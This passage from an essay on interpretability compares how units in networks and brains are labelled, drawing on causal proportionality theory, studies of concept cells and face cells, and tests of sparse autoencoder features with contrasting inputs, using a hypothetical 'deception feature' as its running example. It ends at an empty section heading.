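It is also unclear whether a narrow label is incomplete or false. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, follows Woodward in taking "because it was scarlet" to mean "because it was scarlet rather than some other colour". On that reading, the claim falsely implies that a crimson target would have stopped the pecking. Readers may likewise take "deception feature" to mean that the unit is inactive when there is no deception, and then what Woodward calls an omission is a false claim. The central argument still holds if we state it in terms of inputs. Inputs with the concept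 can show that a label is too broad, but showing that it is too narrow requires inputs without the concept.

### Four kinds of text

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of four kinds of text: deception, fiction, sarcasm and plain statement. A unit is always active on the first three and never on plain statement. A researcher who suspects that the unit detects deception tests it only on deception and plain statement, and it separates the two perfectly. The label "anything but plain statement" would fit this result equally well, because both labels apply to the same half of the test texts.

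Gebharter and Eronen measure proportionality as the mutual causal information divided by the joint entropy of cause and effect, I/H(cause, effect). They chose this ratio to fit Woodward's earlier definition, under which a description should convey when the effect will occur and nothing else. The ratio falls when knowing the cause leaves uncertainty about the effect, or when the cause is described in detail that makes no difference to the effect. The calculation for the label "deception" in the whole collection is as follows.

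1. The unit is active on three quarters of the texts, so its entropy is 0.8113 bits.
2. If a text is deceptive, the unit is certain to be active. If not, the unit is active on two of the three remaining kinds, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. Three quarters of the texts are not deceptive, so the average is 0.6887 bits.
3. The mutual causal information is 0.8113 − 0.6887, or 0.1226 bits.
4. A quarter of the texts are deceptive and activate the unit, half are not deceptive and activate it, and a quarter are not deceptive and don't. The joint entropy is therefore 1.5 bits, and the ratio is 0.1226/1.5, or about 0.08.

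Other descriptions of the cause do better:

| Description of the cause | Response rate | Purity | I/H(cause, effect) | I/H(unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | 100% | 33% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| "Deception or fiction" | 100% | 67% | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| "Anything but plain statement" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Kind of text, with four states | n/a | n/a | 0.41 | 1 |

Like the other ratios, this one does not show whether a label is too narrow or too broad. A unit active only on deception but labeled "anything but plain statement" would also score 0.08, with a response rate of 33% and a purity of 100%.

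Like them, it also depends on how common each kind of text is. If deception, fiction and sarcasm each made up 1% of the collection and plain statement the other 97%, "deception" would score 0.24, three times as much as before, although two in three activations would still be on something other than deception.

The ratio also cannot penalise a label for including a detail that never varies. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives the example of a claim that a pigeon pecked because the target was red and black holes exist. Black holes exist in every situation worth considering, so adding them does not make the match worse. Similarly, if every text in the collection is in English, "deception in English" gets the same score as "deception", whether or not the unit would respond to deception in French.

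### Causes that are true but too narrow

Several philosophers think that proportionality is too strict a requirement on causes. Shapiro and Sober imagine a quantity X that determines another quantity Y, where Y is 6 whether X is 3 or 22. If X was 3, it seems clear that this caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Blanchard adds that changing "X was 3" to "X was either 3 or 22" hardly improves the explanation.

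Woodward accepts the example and no longer requires different states of the cause to go with different states of the effect, but he still requires a full and accurate description of the dependence. By that standard, the four-state description in the table is as good as "anything but plain statement", because it contains no errors and omits nothing. Its ratio is lowered to 0.41 because it distinguishes kinds of text that the unit responds to in the same way. Readers given only the ratio can't tell whether a low score comes from surplus detail or from a mistake about when the unit is active.

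Bontly objects that proportionality is a matter of conversation rather than causation. Drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death, and so did drinking poison. If one of these statements sounds better in a given context, that may be because listeners expect speakers to mention whatever is relevant. Even if Bontly is right about causation, that doesn't help defend a narrow label. A label exists to inform people who haven't seen the data, and they will reasonably assume that whoever wrote "deception" had a reason to leave out "fiction and sarcasm".

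In *Halfway Proportionality*, Vaassen (2022) proposes keeping half of Yablo's principle. In Vaassen's example, Dougie wears a hat every weekday but boots only on Fridays. One Friday he checks the calendar and puts on both. It seems true that the calendar showing a Friday caused him to wear the hat, although any weekday would have done. But it seems false that the calendar showing a weekday caused him to wear the boots, because on a Tuesday he would have worn shoes. Vaassen concludes that a cause must be enough for its effect but may contain more than the effect needs, so a description of a cause can be too narrow and still be true, but not too broad.

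This explains why concept-input tests are so persuasive. They check the half of the principle that a causal claim must satisfy to be true. If the unit responds to every sort of deception, then it is true that deception activates the unit, and this remains true even if fiction also activates it. But a safety team that treats each activation as a sign of deception is relying on the unit being active mainly or only for deception, which belongs to the half of the principle that Vaassen gives up.

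Vaassen defends keeping the requirement that a cause not be too broad. Scarlet reliably leads to pecking in many circumstances, whereas the link between being coloured and pecking fails as soon as the colour changes to blue. Deception may likewise activate the unit reliably wherever a company uses the model. But inferring deception from an active unit would be much less reliable on a website for novelists than in a bank.

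### Descriptions that fit because they are empty

Requiring a description to cover everything that activates the unit solves the problem of scarlet and cyan, but Franklin-Hall argues that it creates a worse one. The pigeon would also peck if somebody offered her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with an electrode. The best description of the cause then seems to be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation", with every other possible trigger added to the list. No scientist would explain a peck this way, and no ecologist would explain a shortage of rabbits by citing foxes, floods, hunters, influenza or earthquakes when the cause was a rise in the number of foxes.

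Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could help. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions, and the long list depends on many. The red target works only in light, for example, and the smell of food may depend on moving air. But one can add these conditions to the description ("a red target in good light, or food in moving air"), and the resulting description is both complete and perfectly stable.

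For a unit, the extreme case is the label "any input that activates this unit". It has a response rate and a purity of 100% and a ratio of 1 but is uninformative, so a high score isn't enough to make a label good. The label is like the explanation given by Molière's doctor that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power, a joke that Franklin-Hall also mentions.

One reply is to allow only natural descriptions, which pick out real divisions in the world. Vaassen reports that Yablo would not replace a more natural description with a less natural one to get a more proportional cause. Franklin-Hall doubts that this restriction achieves much if philosophers just accept whatever scientists already say as their guide to what is natural. The restriction would be even harder to apply to text, because there is no established science of the natural kinds of writing, and "deception"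 and "fiction" both have unclear boundaries.

According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Woodward would reply by representing the target and the tickling as two variables, because an experimenter can change either without the other and they work through different pathways. A single variable that is "on" for either of them hides these differences.

Blanchard appeals to the interventionist view that the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome. Someone who learns that the pigeon pecked because of "a red target, or tickling, or food" still doesn't know which of these to take away. "Scarlet rather than cyan" gives too little information about the other colours, and "red rather than not red" is about right.

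This reply seems the most useful for units, because people read labels to act on them. An engineer who wants to know why a unit was active on a particular message needs to know what to change in the message to make the unit inactive. The empty label doesn't help with that. "Anything but plain statement" helps somewhat, but the engineer still can't tell from it whether the message was sarcastic or a lie.

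### A better score with less information

Gebharter and Eronen raise another problem: the most proportional description of a cause need not be the most informative one. They construct a case in which the broader of two descriptions scores higher on proportionality (about 0.09 against 0.07) but removes less of the uncertainty about the effect (16% against 20%). The broader description can never remove more uncertainty than the narrower one, because merging states of a cause may lose information about the effect but can't add any.

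The four kinds of text show this if we suppose that the unit is active on 90% of sarcastic texts instead of all of them. "Anything but plain statement" then has a ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.35 for the four-state description. Yet the four-state description removes more of the uncertainty about the unit, 86% compared with 81%, and only from it can a researcher learn that every miss is on sarcasm.

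Gebharter and Eronen conclude that specificity is the better guide to how much control a cause gives over its effect, and that proportionality is largely irrelevant to that control. They also argue that Woodward's revised principle amounts to specificity, since it no longer penalises surplus detail. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to predict or control the unit. But choosing labels by specificity alone would favour extremely long ones. A network's input normally determines its activations, so a complete transcript of the input leaves no uncertainty about the unit. Labels have to be short enough to read, so the penalty for surplus detail is useful.

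A description may not need to fit everything into one phrase. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes a hook that can hold 20 pounds and a picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls. Yablo's principle favours "it weighed more than 20 pounds" as the cause. Hitchcock would instead state the weight, 32 pounds, and add a rule that pictures over 20 pounds fall from this hook. The weight and the rule together contain everything in the proportional description. The weight also helps in working out the cost of shipping the picture and whether one person can lift it, whereas the variable "over 20 pounds or not" is of little use for anything except this hook.

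Woodward agrees that Hitchcock's format captures the dependence just as well, but thinks it doesn't settle how much detail to include when describing the cause. For example, predicting the pressure of a thin gas requires its temperature and volume, but not the positions of individual molecules.

Interpretability researchers could adopt Hitchcock's format quite easily. A researcher could choose a standard list of kinds of text and report how often every unit is active on each kind, instead of writing a description tailored to one unit, such as "anything but plain statement". For the imperfect unit, the entries would be 100% for deception and fiction, 90% for sarcasm and 0% for plain statement. A reader could see from these entries that the unit is not a detector of deception. However, the list would have to be long enough to include the units' real triggers, and nobody knows in advance what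 those are.

### One concept or a list

"Deception or fiction or sarcasm" is perfectly proportional in the example, with a ratio of 1. That ratio doesn't show whether a single concept fits the unit. The list of three might suggest that none does, but "anything but plain statement" picks out the same texts and sounds much more like one concept.

These descriptions predict different responses to other kinds of text. If the list is complete, the unit should be inactive on recipes and on sincere metaphors. If the unit responds to anything but plain statement, it should be active on both. If it responds when the writer does not believe the literal meaning of the words, it should be active on metaphors but inactive on recipes and on deceptive texts in which every sentence is true. A researcher can test these predictions by writing such texts and measuring the unit's activation. If one of the simpler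 descriptions correctly predicts the unit's response to new kinds of text, that is decent evidence that the unit represents a single concept.

A tidy phrase that covers all the triggers doesn't make them a single cause. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at both red and yellow targets. Suppose physicists then discover that all red and yellow things, and nothing else, share a microscopic structure that the pigeon's eye can't detect. "Red or yellow" would now correspond to something natural, but it still wouldn't be a single cause of her pecking. The test seems to be whether the triggers produce the effect by similar processes, as the philosopher Michael Strevens has proposed.

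We might also make the opposite mistake and treat a unit's triggers as unrelated when they share something the network uses. Yablo gives a similar case, borrowed from Quine, of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. The brain states that could amount to this desire would look like a jumble to an anatomist, but they are all directed at getting onto the roof. Franklin-Hall notes that whether a description counts as disjunctive depends on the language we state it in. The lack of a single English word for what deception, fiction and sarcasm share is weak evidence about how a network processes them.

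The example also puts every text in exactly one category, but a real text can belong to several, such as a sarcastic speech by a deceitful character in a novel. Deception, fiction and sarcasm can therefore vary independently, and by Woodward's criteria they are probably three causes. A researcher could test all eight combinations, then try to block the unit's response to fiction while leaving its response to deception intact. If this worked, it would suggest that the unit combines separate signals, so the list is the right description and no single concept fits.

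Until somebody has done this, the list is the safer label, though it is longer. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, suggest that people compress what they know about causes and lose some of it. This conflicts with Woodward's preference for describing the dependence in full. A label of three or four words almost inevitably loses some information, and whether the loss matters depends on the reader. "Non-literal text" may be good enough for someone browsing thousands of features, but a reviewer who has to investigate every alarm needs to know that two in three will be about novels and jokes.

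## Brain cells tested with chosen pictures

Neuroscientists were naming brain cells after pictures long before sparse autoencoders existed, and they had the same problem with the names. A brain cell's firing rate is a single number, so we can treat the cell as a unit. But researchers can't show a patient or a monkey millions of pictures, so the results depend heavily on which ones they choose.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

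Some people with epilepsy spend days or weeks with electrodes deep in their brains while doctors look for the source of their seizures. Fine wires at the tips of these electrodes can record single cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual procedure. Researchers show the patient about 100 pictures of familiar people, places and animals, each six times for one second. If a picture makes a cell fire well above its usual rate, they run further tests on that cell a few hours later, which may include other pictures of the same thing.

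One cell responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Cells of this kind, which researchers call concept cells, also respond to a person's written or spoken name, so their responses can't depend only on visual features the pictures share.

The 80 other pictures make this a much better test than the seven of Aniston would have been by themselves, but they weren't the hardest cases. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, report that the cell also fired to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, without Aniston, but did not fire when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt. The label "Jennifer Aniston" was therefore too narrow to cover the response to Kudrow and too broad to account for the lack of response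 to Aniston with Pitt. Kubska and Kamiński report the suggestion that the cell was responding to *Friends*, which would explain both results, though it rests on very few pictures.

Double responses like this are not unusual. Researchers have found a cell that fired to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, and another that fired to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa. A cell in the same patient as the Aniston cell responded to the Sydney Opera House and to a Baha'i temple in India. The patient later confirmed that he did not distinguish between the two buildings, which the researchers could not have learned from the firing, so the cell may have responded to a single concept after all.

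A cell's label can also go out of date. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment in which Ison and colleagues found cells that fired to one picture and not to another, for example to a person but not to a landmark. The researchers then showed the patient composite pictures of the person at the landmark. After the patient had seen these a few times, the landmark activated the cell too.

### How many other things would activate the cell

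Eighty pictures are a tiny sample of what a person can recognise. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), estimated how many things outside the test would activate a typical cell. They assumed that a cell either responds to a thing or doesn't, and that it responds to some share *a* of everything the patient knows. If every value of *a* is equally likely to begin with, and the cell responds to s of the S pictures shown, the probability of each value afterwards is proportional to

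aˢ · (1 − a)^(S − s)

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, this expression is highest when *a* is 1%. But it falls off slowly, so testing one cell with 100 pictures lets us be 95% sure only that *a* is below about 4.6%.

Waydo and colleagues therefore combined the cells in each session, including those that never responded. They used 1,425 recordings from 34 sessions with 11 patients, who saw 88 pictures on average. The average estimate of *a* is 0.54% if a response must be five standard deviations above the cell's background firing, and 1.2% if the threshold is three. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different things, so 0.54% is about 50 to 150 things per cell.

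Such a cell could easily have passed the Aniston test. If it responds to 0.54% of all pictures, it has about a 65% chance of responding to none of 80 picked at random.

Rey and colleagues treat the range of 50 to 150 as an upper bound. The typical cell in these experiments responds to 1–3% of the pictures shown, but the researchers choose pictures that matter to the patient, and those are the most likely to activate a cell. Cells that respond to very few things also tend to go undetected, because a half-hour session probably won't include any of those things. Waydo and colleagues add that many cells near an electrode never fire during a session, so the calculation leaves them out.

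The estimate could also be too low, because some of the cells that never responded to a picture may have had nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of these cells raises the estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%. Waydo and colleagues also consider the possibility that the cells signal how recent or familiar something is. In that case, each cell might respond to only one or a few of the several hundred things the patient is currently keeping track of in memory.

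The assumption that every cell has the same *a* also looks doubtful. It predicts that in a typical session about 16 cells will respond to a total of 18 pictures. In the actual sessions, about 8 cells responded to 16 pictures. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good, but only half the predicted number of cells responded, and the number of pictures per cell was about twice the prediction. Some cells probably respond to many more things than the average and others to far fewer, and nobody knows which kind the Aniston cell was.

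All these counts also depend on what qualifies as a response. Rey and colleagues showed a patient 12 pictures, 35 times each, and found a cell that responded very selectively to Stonehenge. Only 45% of its spikes (electrical pulses) came during the Stonehenge trials. The rest came during the other 11 pictures or between trials, too thinly spread to pass the threshold for a response.

### The picture and the written name

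A large recent study shows how many cells pass the picture test but fail a slightly harder one. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, tested whether concept cells become active again at night after a person has learned something. In the morning, they showed 17 patients 100 to 150 pictures, then wrote a short story for each patient using up to 12 of the pictures that had activated cells. The patients learned the story in the evening and slept while the electrodes recorded. The cells for the story's people and objects became active again during deep sleep.

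Of 1,415 recorded units, 339 responded to at least one picture. Niediek and colleagues removed 25 that responded to more than one, leaving 314 "selective" units. Only 86 of these (27%) also responded to the written name of what was in the picture, and the researchers call only these "concept cells". Some of the other 228 may have responded to the name too weakly to pass the threshold. Others may well have been responding to something visual in that one picture, and the picture test can't distinguish them from concept cells.

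Each of the 314 responded to exactly one picture, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Niediek and colleagues had removed any that didn't, and the evening and next-morning tests seem to have used only the pictures from the story. Even a cell that responds to 1% of everything, which is at least 100 things, would usually pass such a test. If it responds to any of 12 random pictures, there is about a 95% chance that it responds to only one. Nearly half of the recordings also mixed several cells that the electrode couldn't separate, so in some cases the picture and the name may have activated different cells.

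The patients' retelling of the story provides better evidence. Cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the patient mentioned the subject of the picture they responded to, while the patient was trying to remember it and there was nothing relevant to see. Cells in the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex did not, although 123 of them had passed the same picture test. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the hippocampus and amygdala use these cells in remembering. The picture test alone would not have distinguished these two regions from the parahippocampal cortex.

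### Face cells and things that aren't faces

The inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a large region for recognising objects, contains clusters of cells called face patches. Many of these cells respond more to faces than to anything else researchers show the animals. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these "face cells" have a special code for faces or respond to general visual features that faces happen to have.

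Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, recorded from two monkeys using three electrode arrays with about 30 working sites each. When they showed one image at a time, the cells in the patch they studied in both animals fitted the face-cell label well, responding about four times as strongly to faces as to other images and only weakly to bodies.

Arcaro and colleagues then showed whole scenes, shifting each one so that different parts fell on the small area of the visual field that the cells respond to. The cells responded to heads hidden behind boxes or under paper bags. To find out whether the body was responsible, they edited pictures so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. They showed 8 of these pictures to one monkey and 15 to the other, and in both animals the cells responded more strongly to the object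 above the body. In a further test, objects activated the cells only when they were above a body, while real faces produced the same response with or without one.

The cells respond to the objects and the bodies shown together. A researcher who had shown them only separately would have concluded that the cells respond to neither, and testing more single items would not have revealed the response to the combination.

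It is less clear whether these responses are false alarms. A paper bag hides the face but the head is still there, and Arcaro and colleagues think the cells respond to where a face ought to be. Pictures of headless bodies support this. Whichever way up the body was, the response was strongest when the place for the missing head fell on the cells' part of the visual field. If this interpretation is right, the label needs only a small correction, from "face" to "face, visible or expected". Reviewers of *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* asked how many cells the averages included, since readers would want to know how typical the effect was. The published version also shows the effect at individual recording sites, though with more noise.

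Responses to illusory faces, which people see in ordinary objects such as burnt toast, are harder to reconcile with the label "face cell". In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) showed eight monkeys 100 pictures of objects with illusory faces and 100 pictures of the same sorts of object without them. Sites that responded strongly to real faces also responded more to the objects with illusory faces than to those without. By itself, this result is consistent with the cells detecting anything that looks like a face.

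Sharma and colleagues checked this by cutting the pictures into quarters and shuffling them, which mostly destroys the illusion for people. They measured, in standard deviations, how much the cells' responses and people's ratings of how easily they could see a face differed between illusory-face pictures and ordinary ones. They also showed, on their own, the quarters containing the illusory "eyes".

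| Share of the original difference that remained | Central part of the region (monkeys) | Anterior part (monkeys) | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| "Eye" quarters alone | 75% | 78% | 16% |

The 15% comes from people who said they never mentally put the pieces back together. An "eye" on its own might be a hole in a leather belt or an egg yolk. People don't see a face in either, but the cells kept most of their selectivity. How face-like people found a picture explained at most about 2% of the variation in the cells' responses. The cells therefore seem to have been responding to features like dark holes and round shapes, which are common in pictures where people see faces. But the original difference was fairly small, at 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, and the cells may respond differently to real faces.

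According to Sharma and colleagues, Vinken and colleagues showed in 2023 that a cell's preference for real faces can be predicted from features that also apply to other objects. Sharma and colleagues used the same approach for illusory faces. They took descriptions of the pictures from a neural network trained to recognise objects, fitted them to each site's responses using only pictures without real or illusory faces, and predicted how much more the site would respond to illusory faces. The predictions had correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 with the measured values in the two parts of the region. If responses to ordinary objects are enough to predict this preference, "face" may just name the cells' most noticeable trigger.

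### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

Concept cells, which each respond to one person or a few, are at one extreme of the ways a brain could encode faces. At the other extreme, a cell's activity rises steadily along some axis of facial features, for example as the eyes get further apart (Cao, 2025). Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) used such axes to test the two theories of face cells against each other in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*.

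They recorded from face patches in three monkeys and, in the main experiment, showed 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. A neural network supplied 60 numbers to describe the features of each picture. For each cell, Shi and colleagues found the weights that best predicted its response:

r = c · f

Here r is the response, f is the list of 60 features, and c is the list of weights. The weights define the cell's axis, the direction in which its response rises. If the cell uses one general code for everything, its axis should be the same whether we calculate it from faces or from objects.

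The object axis explained none of the variation in a cell's responses to faces, and the face axis explained none in its responses to objects. Shi and colleagues then repeated the calculation in 20-millisecond windows. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis roughly matched the object axis. It then changed direction within 20 milliseconds, and in 62% of the cells in one patch it clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. Objects other than faces produced no such change.

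Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting faces to telling them apart. The early axis points from objects towards faces, so it helps detect a face. Later activity was better for identifying individual faces, if enough cells were used. The two codes were so different that a decoder trained to reconstruct faces from early activity failed completely on late activity, and vice versa.

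Each side of the dispute therefore seems to have been right about part of the response, as Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, points out in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026). The new result is also compatible with successful predictions from non-face images. Since the object axes point towards faces, responses to objects should predict that a cell will respond more to faces than to objects, but they won't predict which faces activate it most after the switch.

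Researchers still disagree about what the switch is. Johannes Fahrenfort told The Transmitter that it could reflect a change in perceptual organisation or in conscious experience. Shi and colleagues also found a weaker version in many cells outside the face patches, for whatever images activated those cells most. The mechanism behind the face patches' late, face-specific code may therefore not be limited to faces.

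Their control experiments show that relying on the strength of a response can be misleading. Pictures of animal bodies without faces produced stronger average responses than some faces but didn't trigger the switch. Some degraded pictures of faces triggered the switch even though they produced weak responses. A researcher who checked only whether the firing passed a threshold could have grouped the bodies with the faces and the degraded faces with the objects.

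### From an active region to a state of mind

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which show roughly which brain regions are active but can't pick out single cells. In a typical study, people do a task that involves some mental process, and the researchers see which regions respond. This is called forward inference. Researchers often want to conclude from an active region that the process took place, which is called reverse inference.

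In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack used Bayes' rule to explain why it is risky to infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. The inference depends on the region's purity for that process, which is the probability that the process took place given that the region was active. Forward inference provides only the response rate, which is the probability that the region is active given that the process took place. A study of one process doesn't measure how often the region is active without it.

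Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, list more than 50 imaging studies of consumers. Different studies in their table connect activity in the insula, a region deep inside the brain, with the prediction of losses, negative feelings, empathic concern and the sensory qualities of food. One study of people's favourite brands connects it with addiction, loss aversion and love. Someone who sees the insula become active when a customer looks at a phone could therefore conclude either that the customer loves the phone or that the customer fears losing money on it.

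The usual reply is that reverse inference is sound if researchers have measured how selective the region is. They can estimate that selectivity with Neurosynth, a tool built on thousands of published studies. *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* used it to find terms that are consistently associated with activity at a location where articles without the term rarely report activity.

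The results still depend on how common the process is. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile*, a study of the intraparietal sulcus, sets the prior probability of every term to 0.5 so that common terms have no advantage over rare ones. As with a balanced test, this overstates the probability of a rare process. The tool's output is useful for ranking terms, but it isn't the probability that a particular person was in a particular state of mind.

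In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz, Poldrack and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the raw data from 30 studies with 837 participants. They labelled every task with terms such as "faces", "places", "words" and "left hand", and trained a decoder to predict the terms from brain activity. They repeatedly left three studies out of the training and tested the decoder on those, so it couldn't succeed only by learning the quirks of particular experiments. It could identify the terms in tasks it had not seen.

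Varoquaux and colleagues also found that helping to predict a term well is not enough to connect a region with it. A decoder may give weight to a region because its activity helps to cancel out something irrelevant, such as the movement of pressing a button. The researchers therefore kept only regions that both responded to the term and helped to predict it.

This is good support for reverse inference about the terms in the atlas, because the data include many tasks in which each term is absent. But the decoder uses a pattern across the whole brain rather than the activity of one region, and most of its terms describe what people saw, heard or did with their hands. It has no term for love or fear of loss, so it can't help with the example of the customer and the phone.

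## Network units tested with inputs made to contain or lack the concept

A network can process thousands of texts in the time a patient with implanted electrodes takes to look at 100 pictures. Researchers can therefore compare a concept with far more alternatives than anyone tried on the Jennifer Aniston cell, but they still have to think of the alternatives that might also activate the unit.

### Building the test

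The researcher starts with a label and has to decide what it covers, which can be hard. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items". If that neuron is inactive on a sentence about mozzarella, it is unclear whether the label is wrong.

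The researcher then writes texts that contain the concept, or has a language model write them, and adds texts that lack it but are otherwise as similar as possible. Since a unit has a separate activation for every token, the researcher also needs one number per text. A common choice is the highest activation in the text, but longer texts tend to score higher on this measure. A unit that is active on one token in a thousand at random will be active somewhere in 6% of texts with 64 tokens, but in 47% of texts with 640. If the texts with the concept are longer, they will seem to activate the unit more even if the concept has no effect.

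Next, the researcher sets a threshold for counting the unit as active. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses, so it's best to choose one before looking at the test results. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes tuning settings on 80% of the texts and keeping the other 20% for the test.

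The last step is to compare how often the unit is active with and without the concept. Some researchers compare average activations instead, using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is a large effect, but a unit with that score can still be an unreliable detector of the concept. If the activations in both groups follow a bell curve, then 29% of the time a random text without the concept will activate the unit more than a random text with it.

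### What each kind of control rules out

The easiest texts to add are plain negatives, which have nothing to do with the concept. They expose units that are active on almost everything. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B whose label mentions climate change and its impacts. The feature is active on more than 96% of all tokens, so it would pass any test that used only texts about the climate. A few sentences about cooking would reveal the problem. However, plain negatives can't distinguish a unit for climate change from one for weather or science journalism.

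Hard negatives lack the concept but resemble inputs that have it, in wording or in topic. As an example of similar wording, a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on text about a photographer adjusting a camera to get the right exposure. As an example of similar topics, layer 18 of the same model has five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and measured all five features on all 50. If the labels distinguished the features well, each feature would have been the most active of the five on its own terms, but only two were.

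These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such problems are. But one hard negative that activates a unit is enough to refute the claim that the unit is active only for a concept, and testing one takes almost no effort.

A minimal pair is two texts that differ as little as possible, one with the concept and one without. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* looks for features that respond to broken grammatical rules, using pairs from BLiMP, a collection that covers 13 grammatical phenomena. In each pair, one sentence follows a rule and the other breaks it. The two sentences are nearly identical in topic, length and style, so these can't explain a difference in activation.

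Even when two inputs differ by only one word, a unit may respond to that word rather than to the concept. Suppose a unit is active on "the keys is on the table" and inactive on "the keys are on the table". It might respond to the grammatical error or just to "is". A second pair, "the key is on the table" and "the key are on the table", separates these possibilities because the sentence with "is" is now correct. A unit that represents agreement errors should be active on "the keys is" and "the key are" and inactive on the other two. Grammar suits this method because changing one word can break a rule. Making an honest paragraph deceptive usually takes more changes, and each is another possible cause of the unit's response.

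The opposite approach keeps the concept and changes everything else. If a unit represents coffee, it should respond to "espresso" and to the German "Kaffee". Another coffee feature in Llama, "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in German and Japanese translations of a passage, although it did not respond to "ristretto" and "crema" in the English original.

Translating a sentence changes its grammar as well as its words. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, avoided this by using Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The same sentence in the two scripts has the same meaning and wording but no tokens in common. Karne took 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the end of each sentence in five Gemma models. For each pair of sentences, Karne divided the number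 of features active on both by the number active on at least one.

| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, same script or language | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase, other script | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentence, other script | 0.28 |

If two sentences activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the features active on one are active on the other. This is good evidence that most of the features don't depend on spelling, since the figure for unrelated sentences is about 44%. But roughly a quarter of the features changed when only the alphabet did, and we can't tell which ones from the averages, so someone who wants to rely on a particular unit has to test it.

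A unit doesn't have to pass all of these controls. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a control should preserve whatever the label implies will stay the same. If "espresso" replaces "coffee" in a text, a unit for the word "coffee" should stop activating, while a unit for the drink should stay active. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected texts that activate the feature, moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on new texts, and stronger if those texts include hard negatives and counterexamples.

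### Three ways to fail

A unit that doesn't match its label may miss part of the concept, respond to other things as well, or respond to a surface cue that usually accompanies the concept. For example, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature labelled "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". A feature labelled with the word "Morocco" was active on "morsel" and "morals".

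The table gives the results we'd expect from four invented units with the label "coffee".

| Test text mentions | Unit for coffee | Misses part of the concept | Also responds to tea | Responds to the letters "coff" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee" | active | active | active | active |
| quantum physics | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| "espresso" | active | inactive | active | inactive |
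| "tea" | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| "coffin" | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

The simplest concept-input test uses only the first two rows, where all four units behave identically. The unit that responds to the letters misses "espresso" and gives a false alarm on "coffin". It will look like a unit that covers part of the concept if a researcher tests only for misses, or like a unit with an extra trigger if the researcher tests only for false alarms. The two results together suggest that the unit responds to a cue.

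Another feature in Llama was labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself and active on "cup of poison". It seems to respond to whatever follows phrases like "cup of" and "drank". Most texts about drinks contain such phrases, which would explain the label.

These failures also have different remedies. If a unit doesn't respond to espresso, a second unit may cover it. If it also responds to tea, "hot drinks" may be an accurate label. If it responds to a cue instead of the concept, a label that names the cue would be accurate too, but the unit would be much less useful for finding the concept, especially where the two often occur separately.

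### Counting misses and false alarms

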